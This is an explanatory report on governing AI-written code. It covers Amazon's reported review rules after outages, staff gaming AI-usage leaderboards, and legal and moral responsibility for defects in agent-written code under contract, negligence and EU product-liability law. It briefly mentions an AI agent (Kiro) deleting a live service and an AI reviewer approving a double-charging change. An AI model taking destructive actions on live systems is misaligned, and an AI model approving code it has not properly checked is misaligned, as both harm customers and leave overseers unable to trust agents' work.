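Other publications repeated the rule, and some changed it. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents it as established, while the headline of TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* extends it to senior engineers. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, includes Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI but still treats the additional senior reviews as fact.

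An entry in the AI incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, shows how such claims can become broader. The entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and includes AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies that AI-written code or AWS was involved in the March incidents. Most of these accounts rely on the Financial Times, so having many of them adds little evidence that the rule existed.

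Other leaked documents describe a different kind of rule, which selects changes by the importance of the system they affect. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the retail site.

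Amazon's denials concern special requirements for people who use AI, so they don't rule out such a policy. Amazon probably tightened review of its critical retail systems. It is unclear whether it also had a rule based on AI use and seniority. The note may have described a plan that Treadwell dropped, or a practice in one part of the company, but Amazon didn't explain the note's wording in either statement.

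### Counting tokens while asking for judgment

Amazon continued to measure AI use after the outages. Earlier in the year, it had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees raised their totals with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. MeshClaw agents can trigger code deployments as well as sort email, so running them needlessly could do damage as well as waste money.

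Amazon said that token statistics wouldn't count in performance evaluations, and later let only each employee and their manager see them. But NeuronFeed quotes one employee as saying, "Managers are looking at it". Another reported boosting their ranking after being told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. That account helps explain why employees might not have relied on Amazon's promise, but it doesn't prove that Amazon broke it, because a manager can mention AI use without citing token statistics.

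In May, Amazon shut down KiroRank, an internal AI leaderboard that it described as an employees' beta project. Its announcement said KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said the dashboard had created extra costs.

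Amazon gave its engineers new guidance in October. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026), a senior engineer in Amazon's retail business, calls token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, but says they correlate well with results that matter. Terkowitz encourages managers to find out why people at the 10th percentile of AI use are using so little, and whether those at the 90th percentile are producing more. Engineers who find that AI doesn't help their work are told to report this as "a finding, not a failing".

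Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, sees a conflict in these instructions: "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, Neely worries that an engineer who reports that a tool didn't help may end up in the group managers are watching.

The same conflict affects reviewers. An engineer who spends the week reading colleagues' agent-written diffs by hand uses almost no tokens, and on a dashboard may look just like someone who refuses to use AI. Counting reviews as well wouldn't help much, because careless approvals would count too. The correlation Terkowitz reports doesn't settle the matter either, because new features appear quickly, while the defects a careful reviewer would have caught may take months to appear. Terkowitz acknowledges that long-term outcomes are slow and hard to measure.

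There is little direct evidence on how usage targets affect review. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' work. After workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on email and messaging more than doubled, and their uninterrupted work time fell by 9%. Careful review needs uninterrupted time, so the drop is worrying. But the analysis doesn't isolate code review, and other changes at those companies may explain part of the result. Chen and Stratton provide more relevant evidence. They found that reviews took longer at firms that adopted AI, although their study wasn't about mandates.

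### What a senior sign-off rule would cost

Other companies might consider such a rule whether or not Amazon adopted it. The incident with the outdated wiki is the best argument for it, because a senior engineer who had worked on the system for years might have known that the wiki was wrong. Senior review can also teach less experienced engineers which parts of an agent's advice to distrust.

The company would have to decide what counts as AI-assisted. A rule covering only changes that carry an agent's marker would probably have missed the wiki incident, in which a person acted on the AI's advice. Most developers at the company use AI every week, so a rule that also covered advice would apply to a large share of all changes and come close to requiring senior approval for everything that junior and mid-level engineers write. Usage logs wouldn't solve this, since they might record that an engineer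 consulted Kiro but not whether its answer influenced a later change.

Authors would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, because declaring it means waiting for a busy senior colleague instead of asking whoever is free. They could hide it without lying outright, by retyping a suggestion or deciding that it was too minor to mention. A usage target encourages engineers to show that they use AI, but they can still hide it on a particular change if the company measures use and labels changes in separate systems. Someone could run agents on pointless tasks to look like an enthusiastic user, then leave the AI label off an important change. The reports about Amazon don't describe anyone doing this, but its leaderboards show that some engineers will manipulate what their employer measures.

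How much time senior engineers spend on review depends on how many changes their colleagues make with agents. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight less experienced ones, each of whom makes one AI-assisted change a day. That is 40 changes in a five-day week. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the two senior engineers together spend a little over 13 hours a week reviewing. If the less experienced engineers each make three changes a day, the low end of what North described at Rewind, the 120 weekly reviews take 40 hours, or half of each senior engineer's working week.

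Not all of this time is additional, because senior engineers would have reviewed some of the changes anyway. The rule mainly shifts reviews from peers to senior engineers, unless the company requires both. The senior engineers could cut each review to five minutes, reducing the total to ten hours a week, but they would be much less likely to notice that a change was based on outdated advice.

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that Amazon was reportedly adding this review work while cutting staff. The figures don't show how many senior engineers left, and Roytburg reports that an earlier round of 14,000 job cuts fell mostly on middle managers. Still, a company can't count the same hour as both saved by AI and available for reviewing its output.

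Seniority is also an imperfect way to choose who approves a change. A senior engineer from another team may know less about the login code than a mid-level engineer who maintains it. A code-owner rule chooses approvers by the files they know, but doesn't guarantee that they are experienced. The reported rule also left out AI-assisted changes by senior engineers, who may have the broadest permissions. TechRadar's version would cover those changes, but would take more of senior engineers' time.

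The other measures that Amazon announced or reportedly adopted don't depend on anyone labeling AI use. They also cover the known incidents differently.

| Measure | December deletion by Kiro | March incident with the outdated wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Only if the engineer was below senior level and the rule covered direct actions on live systems | Only if the engineer was below senior level and advice counted as AI assistance |
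| Peer review for access to live systems | Yes, if the reviewer noticed that the permissions were too broad | Only if the engineer needed that access |
| Two reviews for changes to critical retail systems | No, because the deletion affected an AWS service | Yes, if the system was on the list and the error was in a reviewed change |

For most companies, requiring two reviews on critical systems looks like the better rule. It takes more work per change, but the company can choose how many systems it covers, and engineers gain nothing by hiding that they used AI. The company would still need to measure how much time the reviews take and account for it when setting targets for AI use.

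## Who answers for defects in code nobody fully read

Some defects will get past any review rule a company adopts. When people then ask who is responsible, they may mean who must fix the defect, who faces consequences at work, who is legally liable, or who is morally to blame.

Suppose the online shop also sells a monthly coffee subscription, and in the spring Lena, the head of engineering, decided that AI could approve changes to the billing code without a human reviewer. Kim tells an agent to charge customers who upgrade mid-month only for the days that remain. The agent's code does this, but then charges for the same days again on the next bill. The AI reviewer approves the change, and Omar merges it without reading it. Over nine days, the shop overcharges 4,000 customers by an average of €6 each, or €24,000 in total.

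| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Who must stop the overcharging and return the money? | The team that owns the billing code, with help from finance |
| Consequences at work | Whose job or promotion may suffer? | Depends on the shop's own rule |
| Legal liability | Who must compensate the customers? | Almost certainly the shop |
| Moral blame | Who deserves criticism? | Depends on what Kim, Omar and Lena knew and could control |

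Companies get into trouble when they treat these questions as one. If starting the repair looks like admitting fault, engineers will hesitate, and the overcharging will last longer.

### Putting the fault right

The billing team can undo the merge within minutes, but that only stops new overcharges. Someone still has to find the affected customers, work out what each is owed, send refunds and correct the accounts. This is harder when nobody understood the code. Kim knows what she asked for and Omar knows when the change merged, but neither can explain why the code charges customers twice.

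Some reviewers try to settle who will maintain AI-written code before they accept a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% of practitioners said they required evidence that a known human would maintain the code before they began a detailed review, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. One wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge." These figures are self-reported, so the real shares may be lower. A promise to maintain code also means little from someone who hasn't read it. A team is a safer owner than an individual, who may have left by the time a fault appears.

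### Four rules for consequences at work

If Kim answers for the overcharge because she gave the instruction, she has good reason to write precise instructions and check the result. GitHub's view that whoever commits code is responsible for it has a similar effect. But an alert can start an agent without anyone instructing it, and at Anthropic one agent asked another for a fix. Kim's instruction was also correct, and she could have found the error only by reading the code, which nobody had to do under the shop's policy.

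The shop could instead hold Omar responsible because he merged the change, much as Intercom holds engineers accountable for the changes they ship. GitHub records who pressed the merge button, but Bashi found that this doesn't always show who made the decision. The rule encourages people to read changes before merging them if they have time, and to avoid merging colleagues' work if they don't. If a change merges automatically, there is nobody to hold responsible under this rule.

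Even an engineer who reads every line may approve code without understanding it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis points out that programmers who don't understand a system usually can't make a difficult change to it by hand, so they find out that they don't understand it. Reviewers of an agent's change may not find out, because the code already exists and passes its tests. Spinellis also cites research showing that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as can openers, and that they accept wrong suggestions from automated systems. That research wasn't about code review, so it makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how common it is. A rule that punishes whoever merged the code would treat a careful reader who made a mistake the same as Omar, who never read it.

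Making the billing team answer for defects encourages it to work on tests, monitoring and quick rollbacks, because its members will have to deal with the next failure. The team also needs the power to refuse changes. If Kim works elsewhere in the company and can get a billing change merged with an AI approval, the billing team will answer for work it never saw. In a large team, each member may feel so little of the consequences that nobody does anything differently.

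The last option is to make Lena answer for defects because she set the policy. This gives her a reason to compare the time AI approval saves with the likely harm from its mistakes, and to give reviewers enough time for the changes they still handle. She also has a reason to be too cautious, since people notice a bad merge more than a slow week. Or she could protect herself with a vague policy, such as "engineers must use good judgment", that makes every failure look like someone else's. A specific written policy with her name on it would prevent that, but it wouldn't do much about an engineer who ignores a clear warning.

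The shop can combine these rules. It could expect the billing team to fix the defect, Kim to explain what the change was for, and Lena to explain why nobody had to read it. Omar should face consequences only if he broke a rule he had time to follow. If the policy treated his merge as a formality, he did what the shop wanted. His case would be different if the AI reviewer had warned about double charging and he had dismissed the warning.

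### The Linux kernel's human signature

The Linux kernel project requires a person to take responsibility for any code before accepting it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the statement.

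The Linux kernel documentation requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the license, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that looks for bugs should try to reproduce any that aren't trivial, write and test a fix, and state anything it couldn't test. It then leaves the result for a person to review, and "must never send anything itself".

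The rule followed a discussion at the Linux kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that contributors should disclose the tools they used. Patches written with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it.

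The certificate concerns the right to submit code, so a signature can be valid on a patch that doesn't work. The separate duty to review the code is more relevant to defects, but it relies on the contributor's honesty. Still, anyone who signed a patch without reading it would have broken an explicit rule, and couldn't say they thought the signature was a formality. "Full responsibility" here means responsibility within the project. It doesn't make the contributor liable for every loss a kernel bug causes, and the kernel's license disclaims any warranty.

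If the shop had a similar rule, Kim would have had to read the agent's code and sign it before Omar saw it. She might still have missed the double charge, since she would have been checking work done to her own instructions, but at least one person would have read the code.

### What the shop owes its customers

The overcharged customers agreed to a price and the shop took more, so in most legal systems the shop owes them the difference under their contracts. This is true whether Kim, a contractor or an agent wrote the faulty code, and whether or not anyone read it.

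To succeed in *negligence*, a claimant broadly has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so a claim would add little for the shop's customers. Negligence matters more to people who have no contract with the company whose software harmed them.

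In a negligence case, it would matter that nobody read the change. A court might compare Lena's policy with those of similar companies, and she could have trouble showing that hers was normal, since companies such as Vercel want people to review changes to payments. She would have a better defense if she had tested the AI reviewer on past billing errors and found that it caught more of them than her engineers did. Common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, so even if most companies approve changes without reading them, a court could decide that they are all careless.

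Omar is unlikely to pay the customers himself, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work and the shop has more money than he does. Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. That tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned advice rather than code, but a company that blamed its coding agent would probably do no better.

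### What the agent's vendor covers

The shop would probably have trouble recovering its costs from the vendor that sold it the agent, because of the vendor's terms. Under the business terms that GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, customers were responsible for deciding whether to use the output. All three vendors also offered an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain claims against the customer. It applied, with conditions, to claims that the output infringed someone's intellectual property.

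An indemnity of this kind could help the shop if another company accused it of copying code, but it wouldn't cover refunds for a billing error. Vendors revise their terms often and negotiate different ones with large customers, so the shop's position depends on its own contract. The shop should check separately what the contract says about the AI reviewer, since it may be relying on that product to catch the agent's mistakes.

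### Software as a product under EU law

Under *product liability*, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software in these rules. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

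Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which seemed to leave out those released on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules apply to products released from December 9.

The overcharged customers can't claim compensation under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Losing €6 to a billing error is none of these. The product must also be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and a wrong price doesn't usually make anyone less safe. The customers can still get refunds through contract claims, which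 the directive leaves intact.

Suppose the shop also has an app in which customers store family photos to print on mugs, and the agent's change deletes the photos. Those are private data, so a customer who loses them may have a claim. The shop counts as the manufacturer because it developed the app. The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone at the shop was careless, so the shop couldn't escape liability by showing that three people had read the change.

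Under Article 9, a customer with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the shop to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the pull request, the AI reviewer's findings and the agent's saved sessions. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary. If the shop fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and an app deleting photos would probably qualify. The shop may try to rebut either presumption, but this would be difficult if it had let the agent's records expire.

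A court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that they are likely. This could matter for code written by agents, because if the shop's own engineers can't explain what the change did, a customer will have a good argument that proof is too difficult.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after they released the product. They can't use this defense if the defect comes from a software update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The shop can therefore be liable for a defect that an agent's update introduces a year after release. Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A bug that an engineer would have found by reading the diff is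 unlikely to qualify. The shop also can't use its terms of use to exclude liability to injured customers.

The agent's vendor is a less obvious defendant. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, explained in a presentation on the German bill that software counts as a product but source code alone doesn't. The code an agent writes may therefore not be a product until the shop turns it into a working app. But the agent is itself software, so a customer could argue that a defect in the agent caused the loss of the photos. That seems hard to prove when the shop had a chance to reject the agent's code. If the customer succeeded, though, the vendor couldn't reduce its liability to them just because the shop had also been careless.

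The rules are less clear for software that a company builds for itself. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that using software only internally doesn't make a firm a manufacturer. This seems right for the example given, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use", and the rules also cover products that a business puts into service without selling them. A warehouse operator that writes its own robot software may therefore not be exempt if that software injures a visitor.

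The directive applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after December 8, so an app from 2024 seems to stay under the old law, even if agents have since rewritten much of it. A large enough modification might make it a new product. Courts will have to decide how much modification is enough when a service changes fifty times a day.

### National laws and court decisions

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and it was officially published on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria's consultation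 on a draft ended on November 12, but no government bill was in parliament by December 4.

If a country misses the deadline, customers there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself, but the country's courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws also differ. Finland doesn't allow the defense for undiscoverable defects. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption about technical complexity, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft would let courts order companies to compile existing information into new documents. A Danish court might therefore ask the shop for a readable history of the change instead of a folder of agent logs.

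The new rules cover only products released on or after December 9, so no court can have applied them to a product yet. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the first judgments to clarify when a software fault justifies compensation.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. For now, national law mostly governs financial losses like the overcharge.

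### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software products. Unlike the product liability rules, it imposes duties on manufacturers before anyone claims compensation, and it applies directly in every member state.

Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that a final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the limit is one month.

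The shop wouldn't have to report the double charge under these rules, because it isn't a security problem. If the agent's change had let attackers see customers' photos, the shop would have had a day to send its first warning. Its engineers could send it without fully understanding the code, but they would need to understand the code soon afterwards to describe the problem and fix it.

Broader duties take effect on December 11, 2027, covering how manufacturers plan, design, develop and maintain their products, according to the Commission's summary quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026). Ron Elemans, a developer also quoted there, calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy" and cites at least five years of free security updates as an example. A company that merges agents' code unread may therefore have to maintain it for years after the people involved have forgotten the change.

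The two laws are connected because courts consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a customer shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court presumes that the app was defective. Poor security work could therefore cost the shop a fine and make it easier for customers to win their claims.

### Who deserves the blame

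It is still unclear who is morally to blame for the overcharge. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People usually deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. If neither the maker nor the user of a machine can predict what it will do, blaming either of them seems unfair, and blaming the machine doesn't make sense either. In the shop's case, the agent's vendor had never heard of the coffee subscription, Kim gave a correct instruction, and Omar followed the policy, so it can look as though nobody did anything wrong even though customers lost money.

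Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, worried that someone would get the blame anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of such a system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who becomes a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane in confusing conditions. The pilots got much of the public blame, although the design of the automation had helped put them in that position.

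Omar could easily take the blame for the defect, because his name is on the merge. Whether that would be fair depends on how much control he had. If he had thirty changes to merge that day and his manager counted delays against him, he had little chance to stop this one. If he had a free afternoon and knew that the code charged customers' cards, he could have checked it. Amazon described its December disruption as user error, which similarly risks blaming the nearest engineer, although the company also tightened its own controls.

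A good reply to the responsibility gap is that whoever chose the approval policy remains answerable for it. Lena could have predicted that some bugs would get through, though she couldn't have predicted this one. If one in a hundred AI-approved billing changes contains a serious defect and the shop merges 200 such changes a year, it has about an 87% chance of merging at least one serious defect in that time. Lena can see this without understanding the agent's reasoning, and she can decide whether the time saved is worth the risk.

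But sometimes nobody chose the policy, as when a company never changed the old GitHub setting that let automated approvals count. The people with authority over the setting should then answer for leaving it alone, though only from the time they could reasonably have known about it. If Lena relied on a vendor's misleading claims about its AI reviewer, the vendor shares the blame. If the chief executive demanded more merges and refused to pay for more reviewers, the policy was partly the chief executive's choice.

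A person can also be answerable for a policy without having done anything wrong. If Lena had tested the AI reviewer on past billing errors, limited how many customers a new change could affect, and arranged for quick refunds, she took a reasonable risk that went badly. She would still owe the customers and her engineers an explanation. But if she extended AI approval to billing because the review queue was long, and never measured what the AI reviewer missed, she deserves more of the blame than Omar.
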